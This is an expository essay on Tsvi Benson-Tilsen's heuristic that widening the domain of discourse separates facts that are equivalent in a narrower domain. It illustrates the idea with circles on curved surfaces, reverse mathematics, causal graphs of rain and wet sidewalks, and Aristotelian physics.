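# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's heuristic that expanding the domain of discourse reveals hidden structure

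## The 2022 essay and the problem it addresses

In *Expanding the domain of discourse reveals structure already there but hidden*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2022), proposes a rule of thumb for inquiry. It applies when several facts about a thing all imply one another, so the facts alone don't show which explains which. He advises expanding the domain of discourse to a wider range of things, including some for which one of the facts holds and another fails. The pattern of failures can show an order that was invisible in the narrower range.

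Triangles give a small example, though Benson-Tilsen does not use it. A triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, and the reverse is also true. Someone who had only looked at triangles could prove both directions and still have no way to say which property comes first, or much reason to name them separately. But a four-sided figure can have one property without the other. A rhombus that isn't a square has equal sides but unequal angles, and a rectangle that isn't a square has equal angles but unequal sides. So the two properties are distinct, and something about having exactly three sides makes them occur together.

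In logic, the *domain of discourse* is the collection of things that "for all" and "there is" range over in a statement. "Every figure with equal sides has equal angles" is true when the domain is triangles and false when it is polygons. Two conditions are equivalent over a domain when every case in it satisfies both or neither. They stop being equivalent when the domain is expanded to include a case that satisfies only one. One can expand a domain by adding new objects, such as the four-sided figures in this example, by dropping an assumption, or by intervening from outside to change something one had only observed before.

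### The essay and its author

Benson-Tilsen first completed the essay on 15 May 2022 and published it on his blog. He also posted it to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and to the Alignment Forum, which carries research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. In an opening note, he calls the essay "more like research notes than exposition". He warns that context may be missing, that his use of terms may change from one essay to the next, and that only the blog version is definitely up to date. The warning is fair, since he sketches several of the mathematical claims quickly and puts "I think" in front of at least one.

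Benson-Tilsen's posts tend to reach LessWrong some time after they appear on his blog, and a reader of his *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023) asked why. He answered that the delay is "a makeshift stop-gradient". In neural network training, a stop-gradient blocks the signal that would otherwise adjust some part of the network. Similarly, the delay makes him feel less as if he were writing for LessWrong. He considers the site, "sadly", the best place on the internet that he knows of, but he does not want its overall influence on him. He publishes there immediately when he has written a post for LessWrong. He was describing his general habits, so this is only a likely explanation for the delay of any one essay.

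The blog's front page says that it holds most of his public writing (Benson-Tilsen, 2023). Its 2023 posts range from the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with the full breadth of human intellectual ability) to the history of the word "apology". Commenting as TsviBT on the Effective Altruism Forum, he answered questions about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. Among its contributions, he put first the research on highly capable aligned AI that academia and industry would not produce by default. More recently he has turned to human intelligence amplification, the attempt to make people more intelligent through technology, and he helps direct grants in that field.

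In the May 2022 essay, Benson-Tilsen begins from "a complex system like a mind or an ecosystem" and takes most of his examples from mathematics and biology. He does not mention AI. His reason for caring about minds is clearer in *Structure, creativity, and novelty* (2022), which he completed six weeks later. There he describes the relationship between values and understanding as a confusion that seems to lie on the way to understanding alignment.

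Alignment researchers call work of this kind *deconfusion*, meaning research that aims to make a muddled subject clear enough to think about without contradiction, before anyone attempts a solution. Benson-Tilsen does not use the word in the May essay, but in *A hermeneutic net for agency* he argues that any successful approach to aligned AGI will have to "deconfuse" certain confusions. There, expanding the domain of discourse has become one step in a method for analysing concepts.

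### Facts with no order among them

Benson-Tilsen argues that to understand a complex system, one has to understand a tangle of objects, processes, correlations, constraints and causes. Besides listing these relationships, one needs to know which of them explain, cause or constrain others, in order to find the few underlying facts from which the rest follow. But a set of relationships often gives no basis for saying that one explains another, because the facts can be proved from one another and each is as good a starting point as any other.

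His simplest case is four facts: 3×4=12, 12/4=3, 4=12/3 and 12=4×3. Anyone who knows one of them can derive the rest. Is 12/4=3 true because 12=4×3, or the other way round? Is 12 even because 4 is even, or because 6 is? Benson-Tilsen feels that 3×4=12 is "somehow importantly prior" to 12/4=3, but says he does not know how and asks readers to tell him if they do.

He does not apply his heuristic to the arithmetic, but it can be applied. A multiplication fact and its matching division fact are interchangeable as long as nobody divides by zero. Once zero is allowed, 3×0=0 and 5×0=0 are both true, but neither has a matching division fact, since 0/0 would have to equal both 3 and 5. In this wider domain, every true division statement still implies a true multiplication statement, but the reverse no longer always holds.

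The expansion does reveal some structure, but the implication that survives runs from division to multiplication. If surviving implications were explanations, division would explain multiplication, which is the opposite of what Benson-Tilsen feels. A better case for his intuition comes from asking which operation can define the other. Among nonzero fractions, either can. Division by b undoes multiplication by b, and a×b can equally be defined as a divided by 1/b. Once zero is included, defining multiplication through division fails because 1/0 does not exist, while defining division as the undoing of multiplication correctly gives no answer for 0/0. In the larger domain, then, division depends on multiplication but not the reverse, which may be what he senses. This is at least a reason to distinguish "implies" from "explains" when interpreting the results of any expansion.

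The question about evenness can be treated in a similar way. If 12 is written as 3×4, changing the 4 to a 5 gives 15, which is odd, so the evenness of the product depends on the 4. If 12 is written as 2×6, changing the 6 to a 5 gives 10, which is still even because of the 2, so the evenness does not depend on the 6. Seeing this requires looking at the neighbours of 12 and specifying which product is meant.

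### Waves and parasites

The traits of a living species, like the facts of arithmetic, can each follow from the others. Benson-Tilsen gives two reasons why this is plausible. Sometimes the link is almost logical; for example, an animal that totally consumes its prey also kills it. In other cases the link is a feedback loop, common in biological and mental systems, in which each trait helps to produce the other.

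Benson-Tilsen's physical example of a loop is wind blowing over water. The wind pushes on the raised part of a wave and lifts it further, and the higher wave then gives the wind more to push on. He answers "both" to the question of whether the wind's push causes the wave's height or the height causes the push.

The biological example has more steps. A parasite evolves chemical defences that work against the immune system of one of its host species. The parasite now does better in that host than in another, so it evolves to swim to the top of the lake, where that host lives. It therefore ends up in that host more often, which increases the pressure to refine these defences. Eventually, the parasite swims to the top of the lake because it makes a certain protein, and it makes the protein because it swims there.

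Unlike the facts about 3, 4 and 12, these loops run in time, which matters for the heuristic. Over a short enough interval, there is an order of events. A wave of a given height catches a certain amount of wind, which then makes the wave higher. The order disappears only when someone speaks of height and wind-catching in general, at the level of what Benson-Tilsen calls "zoomed-out causality". People therefore often want to know how a loop began, why it runs here and not elsewhere, and what stops it.

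Answering those questions requires cases outside the loop. For an organism, Benson-Tilsen suggests looking at species that live nearby, species that make their living in a similar way, close relatives on the evolutionary tree, and earlier times. One can then ask why this worm evolved in this way rather than some organism from a distant branch, why more worms from the same branch did not, and why this worm was not "stuck behind an activation barrier", meaning blocked by intermediate stages too disadvantageous to pass through. To take an invented example, if a biologist found a close relative that makes the same protein but lives at the bottom of the lake, that would show the protein is possible without the habitat. If the common ancestor had also lived at the bottom and made the protein, the defences would have come first in this lineage, however closely the two traits are linked today.

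For waves, he asks why the little waves between the big ones do not grow big themselves. A little wave also has a raised side for the wind to push on, so the loop alone does not explain why it stays small. He also asks whether waves would form at all if a perfectly uniform wind passed over perfectly flat water, and what would break the symmetry. Every point on the surface would be alike, with no crest for the wind to catch, and the loop only explains how a wave grows once it has started.

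Benson-Tilsen raises these questions without answering them. He claims only that when two features reinforce each other, this does not show that they are one feature, that they will go together in every other setting, or that neither came first. One reader praised the examples but reported being left confused about waves.

The same reader compared the heuristic with an essay by Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, on what thought experiments are for. In the reader's summary, Kuhn held that people often merge two variables into one and that a thought experiment can separate them. Young children who watch someone pour water from one glass into a taller, thinner one will often say that there is now more water. Judging by the water line works among glasses of the same width, because height and volume rise together, but it fails when the widths differ. Benson-Tilsen liked the connection. The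 example adds something to his own cases, in which the inquirer already has two names and wants to know how the things named are related. The child has a single idea where two are needed, and the wider range of glasses gives a reason to split it.

### The heuristic as a procedure

Benson-Tilsen does not set his advice out in steps, but his closing remarks contain the parts of a procedure. If we can understand the assumptions that make two statements equivalent, he writes, we might be able to drop some of them and find that the statements are equivalent no longer. With triangles as the example, it goes like this:

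1. List the conditions that imply one another. Here they are equal sides and equal angles.
2. Find the assumptions that make them equivalent. Three rods hinged at their ends make a rigid frame, so the lengths of a triangle's sides fix its angles. It is also true of every triangle that a circle passes through all its corners.
3. Relax one assumption and keep the others. Allow more than three sides, for instance, but still require the corners to lie in order round a single circle.
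4. Look for cases that separate the conditions. An oblong fits inside a circle and has equal angles and unequal sides. No figure in this domain does the opposite, because equal sides cut off equal arcs of the circle, and equal arcs make equal angles.
5. Record which implications survive. Equal sides still imply equal angles, and equal angles no longer imply equal sides.

The fifth step gives a one-way relation where triangles gave only an equivalence, but it depends heavily on the third step. If we also drop the circle, so that the domain is all polygons, the leaning rhombus comes back in and neither condition implies the other. An expansion can be too small to separate anything or so large that no relation is left, and the heuristic includes no rule for where to stop.

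Benson-Tilsen is aware of some of this. He cautions that dropping assumptions "may not be easy or unambiguous", and observes that the old statements have to acquire a meaning in the new setting, by a process he calls unexplained and hopes is not completely arbitrary. For example, if a polygon's sides may cross, someone has to decide which angle at each corner to measure before "equal angles" means anything. The same kind of decision comes up in the case he works out most fully, the circle, where he moves four equivalent conditions from the flat plane to curved surfaces.

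## The circle: four definitions that separate on other surfaces

Benson-Tilsen takes a smooth closed curve in the flat plane and lists four conditions it might satisfy:

- Equidistance: some point is equally far from every point of the curve.
- Constant curvature: the curve turns at the same rate all the way round.
- Greatest area: no curve of the same length encloses more.
- Symmetry: the isometries of the plane (motions that preserve all distances) that carry the curve to itself form a nontrivial connected compact group. Roughly, the curve can slide along itself continuously until it is back where it started.

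In the plane, a curve that meets any one of these conditions is a circle, so it also meets the other three. A reader pointed out a mistake in the symmetry condition. Reflections also map a circle to itself, and no continuous path of isometries leads from a rotation to a reflection, so the full symmetry group is disconnected. Benson-Tilsen agreed and suggested saying that the group "contains such a group". He added that the curve might also have to be "nowhere constant", which would exclude a curve that stays at a single point.

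Each condition can be used to prove the others. If every point of the curve is at distance R from a centre, its curvature is 1/R everywhere. Conversely, if a curve in the plane has constant curvature k, moving a distance 1/k inwards at right angles to the curve leads to the same point from everywhere on it, and that point is the centre. For the area condition, *The Isoperimetric Inequality* (Osserman, 1978) gives the formula L² ≥ 4πA for a simple closed curve of length L enclosing area A, with equality only for circles.

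Benson-Tilsen writes that "we might have nothing to say" if someone asks whether a circle has constant curvature because it maximises area, or the other way round. He sees the same problem in the question "Why does a wheel roll?" One answer goes from the wheel's symmetry to its constant curvature, and then to the rim's equal distance from the axle. The chain could just as validly end with the fact that the rim encloses the greatest area for its length, but few people would accept that as the reason. Someone asking why the axle stays level would go straight to the equal distance.

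### Moving the conditions to curved surfaces

On a curved surface, the conditions need new definitions. Distance becomes the length of the shortest path within the surface. Curvature becomes geodesic curvature, which is how sharply a curve turns as measured within the surface. It is zero for the straightest possible curves, known as geodesics. A traveller following the equator of a globe turns neither left nor right, so the equator has zero geodesic curvature even though it bends in space. Circles nearer the pole do turn. On a sphere of radius 1, a circle at distance r from the pole has geodesic curvature cot r, by a formula derived by Sangston, in *If all circles have constant geodesic curvature, does the surface have constant curvature?*

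The area condition needs more care than the essay gives it, because a closed curve on a sphere has an area on each side. A very crinkled curve of length 1 can surround a tiny patch and leave almost the entire sphere on its other side. Crinkling it further leaves still more, so there is no greatest area for that length. In *The Isoperimetric Problem on Surfaces*, to which the essay refers readers, Howards, Hutchings and Morgan (1999) instead look for the shortest curve that encloses a given area. In the plane, both versions give the same curves, because a longer circle always encloses more. From here on, "greatest area" means that no shorter curve encloses the same area.

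With that change, Benson-Tilsen is right that all four conditions agree again on a round sphere. They also agree on the hyperbolic plane, which has the same saddle-like bend everywhere. *Convex polygons and the isoperimetric problem in simply connected space forms* (2024) proves that circles are the only solutions to the isoperimetric problem on both.

### Where the conditions come apart

As an example of constant curvature without the other conditions, Benson-Tilsen suggests a curve of constant curvature that starts near the corner of a cube. The conditions are about closed curves, but he doesn't say whether this one closes. Three right angles meet at the corner, so if we cut along an edge and flatten the three faces, they form a sheet with a quarter missing. On this sheet, the curve follows an ordinary circle. If the corner is inside that circle but not at its centre, the curve returns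 to the cut after going 270° around the corner, but at a different distance from it, so it misses its starting point.

Couturier (2019), in *Self-similar shapes under Errera division rule on the cone*, gives the general rule that such a curve closes only if the angle around the tip is a rational multiple of 360°. Otherwise it winds round forever and fills a ring. The angle around a cube's corner is 270°, and the least common multiple of 270° and 360° is 1080°, so the curve closes after four turns if it is small enough to stay on the three faces. It crosses itself in doing so, and therefore separates the conditions only if we allow curves that cross themselves.

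An ellipsoid with three unequal axes gives a cleaner case. It has three equators, each a geodesic that halves the surface. *Isoperimetric problems on the sphere and on surfaces with density* (Engelstein, Marcuccio and colleagues, 2009) proves that the shortest equator is the shortest curve that halves the area, so the longest equator fails the area condition. It also fails the symmetry condition, because no continuous rotation preserves such an ellipsoid. Finally, it fails equidistance. If all points of a curve are equally far from a point p, the shortest path from p to each of them must meet the curve at a right angle, or some neighbouring point would be closer. But the paths that leave the longest equator at right angles from the ends of the long and middle axes meet only at the ends of the short axis, and they have different lengths. The longest equator therefore has constant curvature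 but none of the other three properties.

The outer equator of a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, is symmetric because the torus can spin about its axis. It is a geodesic, so its curvature is constant. But it encloses no area, since cutting along it leaves the surface in one piece. It is also not equidistant from any point of the surface, because the paths perpendicular to it run round the tube and never meet one another at a common centre.

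Benson-Tilsen gives an example of a curve that encloses the greatest area for its length but whose points aren't all the same distance from its centre. He imagines a circle on the ground just large enough to go round two tall, thin towers standing close together. If each tower has a radius of 1 metre and a height of 50 metres, and the gap between them is 1 metre, a circle with a radius of 3 metres encloses about 657 square metres of surface, including the towers' walls. A loop of the same length round only one tower encloses at most about 342 square metres, and among loops of that length round both towers, a circle encloses the most ground. But the distances from the centre to points on the circle differ, because a path to a point behind a tower has to go round the tower or over it.

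The essay's claim about cones needs correcting. Benson-Tilsen writes that some maximal-area curves on a cone are symmetric and equidistant, and others are equidistant but not symmetric. Circles round the tip belong to the first group. The second group would have to be circles away from the tip, which have the greatest area only among nearby curves. For example, rolling a half-disc of paper into a cone makes the angle around the tip π. On this cone, a circle of length 2π round the tip is at distance 2 from it and encloses an area of 2π, while a circle of the same length away from the tip has radius 1 and encloses only π. Howards and colleagues prove that on any circular cone, the shortest curve enclosing a given area is a circle round the tip.

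The essay gives no example of a symmetric curve that encloses an area without having the shortest possible perimeter for that area. The equator is one, if the Earth is treated as a smooth flattened ellipsoid. It is symmetric, its curvature is constant, and every point on it is the same distance from the North Pole, but a meridian loop through both poles also halves the surface and is about 67 kilometres shorter.

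It also doesn't give an example of a curve that stays the same distance from a point but lacks constant curvature. On the side of an egg, paths leaving a point towards the sharper end bend together more than those heading for the blunt end, so a small circle drawn at a fixed distance from that point turns at different rates in different places. Mathematicians have therefore had to separate two senses of the word. The *Geodesic circle* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives one based on equal distance and another, due to the geometer Gaston Darboux, based on constant geodesic curvature.

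| Curve | Equidistance | Constant curvature | Greatest area | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle in the plane or on a round sphere | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Off-centre curve round a cube corner | no | yes | no, crosses itself | no |
| Longest equator of an ellipsoid with unequal axes | no | yes | no | no |
| Outer equator of a torus | no | yes | encloses no area | yes |
| Circle round two towers | no | yes | yes | no |
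| Circle round the tip of a cone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Circle away from the tip of a cone | yes | yes | only locally | no |
| Earth's equator | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Small circle on the side of an egg | yes | no | no | no |

### The implications that survive

Symmetry implies constant curvature on every surface. The isometries in the group slide the curve along itself, so they can carry any of its points to any other. Isometries preserve distances within the surface, and therefore how sharply a curve turns, so the curvature is the same at every point.

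A curve that encloses the greatest area for its length also has constant curvature, with some exceptions. Howards and colleagues interpret geodesic curvature as the rate at which a curve's length grows as it is pushed outwards to enclose more area. If a curve turns more sharply at one place than at another, it can be pushed in slightly at the sharp place and out at the gentle one so that the enclosed area stays the same. The inward push removes more length than the outward push adds, so the new curve is shorter, and the original did not enclose the greatest area for its length. According to *Convex polygons and the isoperimetric problem in simply connected space forms*, the geometer Jakob Steiner mentioned this result in 1842 and Ferdinand Minding proved it in 1878.

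Benson-Tilsen says only that maximal area "sort of implies" constant curvature. One difficulty is that a best curve may not exist. Howards and colleagues describe an endless, narrowing horn on which bands of a given area can slide outwards while their edges shrink towards zero length. A best curve can also press against itself, and the argument fails where it touches because the curve has no room to move there. The best boundary may also have several pieces. On a cylinder of radius a, it is a small circle for areas below 4πa² and a pair of circles round the cylinder for larger areas.

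The implication also doesn't show that every curvature occurs. As the enclosed area grows from zero to the whole area of a sphere-shaped surface, the best curve starts as a tiny circle with very large curvature and ends as a tiny circle around what is left, with very large negative curvature. Sergei Novikov, following an idea of Vladimir Arnold's, conjectured in 1982 that every such surface has a simple closed curve of every positive constant curvature. Ketover (2026), in *Non-existence of closed embedded magnetic geodesics*, disproves this with a sphere that has three long, thin legs and no such curve of curvature 1/2. A curve of that curvature would be shorter than 8π, which is too short to reach the end of a leg and return, and the rest of the surface has no room for one. The best curves on this surface probably jump from one family to another, skipping the curvatures in between.

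For equidistance, Benson-Tilsen suggests that symmetry is enough if the group leaves some point p fixed. This is true because the isometries keep p still and carry any point of the curve to any other, so every point of the curve is equally far from p. He is unsure whether the curve includes all the points at that distance. On a surface without edges or missing points it does, because the rotations about p carry any direction at p to any other. His guess about which surfaces always have such a fixed point is also right for the sphere and the plane. Rotating a sphere-shaped surface always leaves a point still, for the same reason that wind on a globe always has a calm spot, whereas rotating a torus can move every point.

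These results also show why the conditions are equivalent in the plane. Sangston proves that if all small circles around every point have constant geodesic curvature, the surface itself must have the same curvature everywhere. Constant curvature isn't quite enough to make the conditions equivalent. A cylinder is as flat as the sheet of paper it is rolled from, but a circle around it is symmetric even though its points are not all the same distance from any point on the surface. The plane also has no holes or tubes for a curve to go around.

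### Adding new elements

In all these examples, the wider domain contains more surfaces and curves. A domain can also grow by adding new elements to a single structure. Benson-Tilsen doesn't discuss this case, but calculus has a standard example. The function 1/(1+x²) is smooth on the entire real number line. For x between −1 and 1, it equals the infinite sum 1 − x² + x⁴ − x⁶ + …, but for every other real x the sum diverges. At x = 2, it begins 1 − 4 + 16 − 64, and the running total swings ever more widely. Yet the function itself is still smooth at x = 1, where its value is 1/2.

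We can see the reason once we allow complex numbers, which include a number i whose square is −1. The denominator 1+x² is zero at i and −i, so the function blows up there. A series of this kind converges inside a disc in the complex plane that extends to the nearest such point, and i and −i are both at distance 1 from 0. Likewise, a series centred on a real number a converges up to a distance of √(1+a²), the distance from a to i. Someone who knew only the real numbers could find and prove this pattern, but wouldn't know that √(1+a²) is the distance to a point where the function blows up.

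Here the new elements explain a fact about the old ones without breaking any equivalence. Bellomo (2021), in *Domain Extension and Ideal Elements in Mathematics*, compares accounts of what makes a domain extension good. For the philosopher Kenneth Manders, good extensions contain solutions to equations that can be stated in the old domain but not always solved there. For example, only some quadratic equations have real solutions, but all of them have complex ones. Manders calls this "squeezing out the middle case". Paola Cantù, another philosopher, finds in mathematicians' own writings the related motive of removing exceptions to make theories more general and therefore simpler.

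In an 1854 lecture, the mathematician Richard Dedekind asked how to multiply by a negative number, given that multiplication begins as repeated addition and nobody can add something minus one times. He held that we should keep the laws that characterise multiplication and let them determine the answer. For example, 5 × (2 − 3) should equal 5 × 2 − 5 × 3, so 5 × (−1) has to be −5.

Dedekind's rule partly explains how old statements get their meaning in a new setting. Geodesic curvature is a reasonable extension of ordinary curvature because it keeps two of its laws: it is zero on the straightest curves, and it measures how length grows with area. But the rule doesn't specify which laws to keep. Bellomo points out that the extension from positive whole numbers to all whole numbers fails if "every number is greater than zero" is one of the laws that must be kept.

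### Implication, explanation and the choice of domain

A one-way implication need not be an explanation, even though the one in the power series example feels like one. "Symmetric and longer than a metre" implies constant curvature, and not the reverse, but the length is irrelevant. Even when the implication is natural, the explanation can depend on how the curve was made. If someone lays a loop of thread in a flat soap film and bursts the film inside it, the thread springs into a circle because the remaining film shrinks and leaves the largest possible hole. A circle drawn with compasses is round because the pencil stayed at a fixed distance from the point. The two curves have identical geometry, so comparison with other surfaces can't show which explanation applies to which curve.

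The wider domain can rule out explanations. The longest equator of the ellipsoid has constant curvature without symmetry, so constant curvature can't fully explain why a circle in the plane is symmetric, and something about the plane must also contribute.

A more serious problem is that a different choice of domain can reverse the order. Among polygons with a circle through their corners, equal sides imply equal angles, but not the reverse. Every triangle also has a circle inside it that touches all its sides. Among polygons with that kind of circle, equal angles imply equal sides, while the leaning rhombus has equal sides and unequal angles. Both domains are natural extensions of the triangles, and they give opposite answers about which property comes first.

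Bellomo describes a similar dependence in Manders's account, where the complex numbers count as complete among all fields (number systems with the usual four operations), but the real numbers are already complete among ordered fields.

This objection is limited because expanding a domain can destroy implications but never create them. An implication that holds on all surfaces also holds on any selection of them, so the step from symmetry to constant curvature is unaffected. Only the failures depend on which surfaces we choose. Howards and colleagues show that on a paraboloid (a round bowl), the shortest curve enclosing any given area is a horizontal circle. Greatest area therefore implies symmetry there, and breaking that implication takes a surface like the one with two towers. For the polygons, the safe conclusion has to include the assumption about the circle through the corners.

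Benson-Tilsen suspects that the order among the circle conditions may already have been implicit in the proofs for the plane, but he doesn't know how to make that clear when the conditions are logically equivalent. One way is to check which facts about the plane each proof uses. The proof that symmetry gives constant curvature uses only that isometries preserve turning, which they do on every surface. The proof that constant curvature gives equidistance needs all the walks of length 1/k to end at one point, and on most surfaces they don't. One planar proof that the best curve is a circle, given by Howards and colleagues, cuts the curve along a line that halves its area, then joins one half to its own mirror image. The plane has mirror lines in every direction, but the ground with two identical towers on it has only two.

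## Axioms, causes and rival theories

Checking which facts about the plane a proof uses is a small-scale version of *reverse mathematics*, a field in which logicians work out which axioms a theorem needs. Benson-Tilsen takes one of his examples from this field. Here the domain of discourse is a collection of *models*, the structures in which given axioms are true. With fewer axioms, more structures count as models, and in some of the new ones, one statement may be true and another false, even though both were true in all the old ones.

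The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024) gives Euclid's parallel postulate as an early case. In its usual modern form, the postulate is that exactly one line through a point not on a given line never meets that line. If we accept all of Euclid's postulates, we can prove Pythagoras's theorem, and the theorem and the parallel postulate are trivially equivalent because both are true. If we assume only the other postulates, the hyperbolic plane is also a model, and both statements are false there. We can still prove each from the other, but this equivalence is now informative, since it shows that Pythagoras's theorem needs the parallel postulate.

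### Three theorems and three systems of axioms

Benson-Tilsen compares three theorems:

- Gödel's completeness theorem: in first-order logic, where "for all" ranges over individual things, every set of axioms that is free of contradiction has a model.
- The Jordan curve theorem: a closed curve in the plane that never crosses itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside.
- The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem: every bounded infinite sequence of real numbers contains a subsequence that approaches a limit.

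He writes that over weak axioms the first two are equivalent and the third is strictly stronger, and that this comparison would be meaningless in standard set theory. It would be more accurate to say that the third is not stronger there, because mathematicians can prove all three from the usual axioms, so each implies the others.

He doesn't name the weak axioms, but the usual choice of base theory is a system called RCA₀. Simpson (2006), in *Subsystems of Second Order Arithmetic*, defines it along with several stronger systems, all of which deal only with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Real numbers enter as sequences of fractions, which sets of whole numbers can encode. Three of the systems matter here:

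- RCA₀ has the basic rules of arithmetic, a limited form of induction, and an axiom that guarantees only those sets a computer program could work out from sets already given.
- WKL₀ adds weak König's lemma: every infinite tree that offers at most two ways onward at each point contains an infinite path.
- ACA₀ adds every set that a formula about whole numbers can define, such as the set of all programs that eventually stop.

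According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel's theorem is equivalent over RCA₀ to weak König's lemma, and the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem is equivalent to the axiom that ACA₀ adds. Nobuyuki Sakamoto and Keita Yokoyama proved in 2007 that the Jordan curve theorem is also equivalent to weak König's lemma, a result Kihara cites in *The Brouwer invariance theorems in reverse mathematics*. The essay's comparison is therefore correct with RCA₀ as the base theory.

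### A model that separates them

The smallest model of RCA₀ contains the ordinary whole numbers and only the computable sets, those whose membership some program can decide. Simpson uses it to show that RCA₀ isn't enough to prove the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem. In a slightly simplified version of his argument, we number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and run them side by side, starting one more at each step. Whenever program n stops, we add 1/2ⁿ to a running total. The total never falls and never exceeds 1, so if the theorem holds, it approaches a limit.

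We could use that limit to work out which programs ever stop. For program 10, we would wait until the total was less than 1/2¹⁰ below the limit. If program 10 hadn't stopped by then, it never would, because its contribution would carry the total past the limit. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide which programs stop. The limit is therefore not computable and doesn't exist in this model, although the sequence of running totals does.

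Weak König's lemma fails in the same model. Suppose we label every program 0 or 1. A program that outputs 0 when given its own number must be labelled 1, a program that outputs 1 must be labelled 0, and any other program can have either label. The partial labellings that no program's output has yet contradicted form an infinite tree, which a computer can generate. An infinite path through the tree is a complete labelling. But no program can compute one, because when given its own number it would have to output its own label, and the rules require the two to differ.

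To build a model that separates the theorems, logicians start with the computable sets and add a path through each infinite two-way tree that lacks one, together with everything computable from the sets they have so far. The new sets produce new trees, so they repeat the process. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare's low basis theorem of 1972 lets them choose the paths so that which programs stop cannot be computed from any set in the model. Every infinite two-way tree in the finished model has a path, so Gödel's theorem and the Jordan curve theorem hold. The running totals still have no limit in the model, so the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem fails.

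| Sets in the model | Gödel's theorem and the Jordan curve theorem | Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Computable sets only | false | false |
| Paths added, but nothing that reveals which programs stop | true | false |
| All sets definable in arithmetic | true | true |

No model of RCA₀ has the remaining combination, because the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem implies weak König's lemma.

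Kihara proves that in every model of RCA₀ where weak König's lemma fails, there is a continuous map from four-dimensional space into three-dimensional space that sends no two points to the same place. He leaves open whether RCA₀ alone rules out such a map from three-dimensional space into the plane.

### Whether an equivalence shows what a theorem depends on

Simpson's "Main Question" is which set existence axioms are needed to prove the theorems of ordinary mathematics. An equivalence over RCA₀ is then taken to show which of these axioms a theorem depends on, which Eastaugh (2018) calls the standard view in *Set existence principles and closure conditions*. He finds it striking that almost all theorems about countable structures, or structures that countable ones can represent, are equivalent to one of just five systems. But he argues that we should understand set existence principles as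 closure conditions, which require a collection of sets to contain whatever one can make from its members in a certain way. Weak König's lemma, for example, requires a collection containing an infinite binary tree to contain some path through it, but doesn't guarantee any particular set.

Another difficulty is that the result depends on how one states the theorem. Simpson lists a version of Gödel's completeness theorem that RCA₀ can prove, but it covers only sets of axioms that include all their own consequences. Another theorem of Jordan's is about writing a function as the difference of two functions that never decrease. According to *The reverse mathematics of theorems of Jordan and Lebesgue* (2017), this theorem is equivalent to ACA₀ if all the functions must be continuous, and to WKL₀ if the two that never decrease may have jumps.

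The choice of base theory matters too, as the choice of surfaces did for the circle. If the base theory includes weak König's lemma, Gödel's theorem and the Jordan curve theorem are trivially equivalent again, and a base theory weaker than RCA₀ might separate them.

Here too, one theorem can imply another without explaining it. Over RCA₀, the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem implies the Jordan curve theorem, but few people would say that a loop has an inside because bounded sequences have convergent subsequences. The ordering of theorems by implication is better understood as a measure of how far each theorem's required sets go beyond the computable ones.

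### Rain and wet sidewalks

In the mathematical cases, all the conditions or theorems are true in the original domain, and the question is how they are related. Benson-Tilsen's causal example instead starts with two rival accounts, at most one of which is right. In one, rain makes the sidewalk wet, and the wet sidewalk makes people slip. In the other, slipping makes the sidewalk wet, and the wetness makes it rain. The second account is absurd, but records of rain, wetness and slipping can't rule it out.

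Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the sidewalk is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of the others. The sidewalk is then wet on 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of all days. Rainy days make up 27 of those 34 percentage points, so seeing a wet sidewalk raises the probability of rain from 30% to about 79%. Suppose also that someone slips on 20% of days when the sidewalk is wet and 5% of days when it is dry, or about 10% of all days.

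Under the graph Rain→Wet→Slip, the probability of any combination of the three is

P(rain) × P(wet given rain) × P(slip given wet).

Under Slip→Wet→Rain, it is

P(slip) × P(wet given slip) × P(rain given wet).

In both graphs, once we know whether the sidewalk is wet, rain gives no further information about slipping. Whenever that is true, the two products are equal by the definition of conditional probability. Any set of frequencies that fits one graph therefore fits the other, no matter how many days we record. A third graph, in which wetness causes both rain and slipping, fits the same frequencies.

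The graphs give different predictions for what would happen if someone threw a bucket of water on the sidewalk. This intervention makes the sidewalk wet regardless of the usual causes, so its wetness is no longer evidence about them. The wetness still has its usual effects.

| | Rain→Wet→Slip | Slip→Wet→Rain | Rain←Wet→Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain after seeing a wet sidewalk | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
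| Chance of a slip after seeing a wet sidewalk | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance of rain after wetting the sidewalk by hand | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Chance of a slip after wetting the sidewalk by hand | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Benson-Tilsen describes the intervention as inserting yourself as a new causal factor, and treats it as an example of adding variables. Sometimes observing an extra variable is enough. Suppose a sprinkler on a timer wets the sidewalk on some days. If wetness caused rain, it would rain more often on those days. If it doesn't rain more often, and nothing else links the timer to the weather, wetness doesn't cause rain.

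This kind of expansion needs new facts about the world. With the circle or the three theorems, someone could find the separating cases by thought alone, because the surfaces and models only had to be possible. Thought alone can also show that the graphs imply different results for the bucket, but someone has to throw the water to find out which graph is right. The test has to change only wetness. Soapy water would make people slip more even if there were no arrow from Wet to Slip.

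### Theories that make the same predictions

Benson-Tilsen also imagines patching Aristotle's theory of motion until it agrees with Galileo's about how ordinary objects fall, fly and collide. He expects that someone thinking in terms of the patched theory would still have more trouble than a Galilean in adapting their ideas to electromagnetism. He doesn't describe the patches, but one can construct an example.

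Aristotle held that a thrown stone needs something to keep pushing it, and that heavy things fall because their natural place is the centre of the world. Galileo held that the stone keeps its horizontal speed without a push while its downward speed grows at a steady rate, so its path is a parabola. We can patch Aristotle's theory by giving the stone an inner mover that maintains its horizontal speed, and by letting its tendency towards its natural place add downward speed at Galileo's rate. The patched theory then predicts the same parabola as Galileo's.

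An electron shot between two electrically charged plates also follows a parabola, which may curve upwards. To explain this, the Galilean needs only a new cause of steady acceleration, while the Aristotelian has to explain why the electron's natural place moves when someone swaps the charges on the plates.

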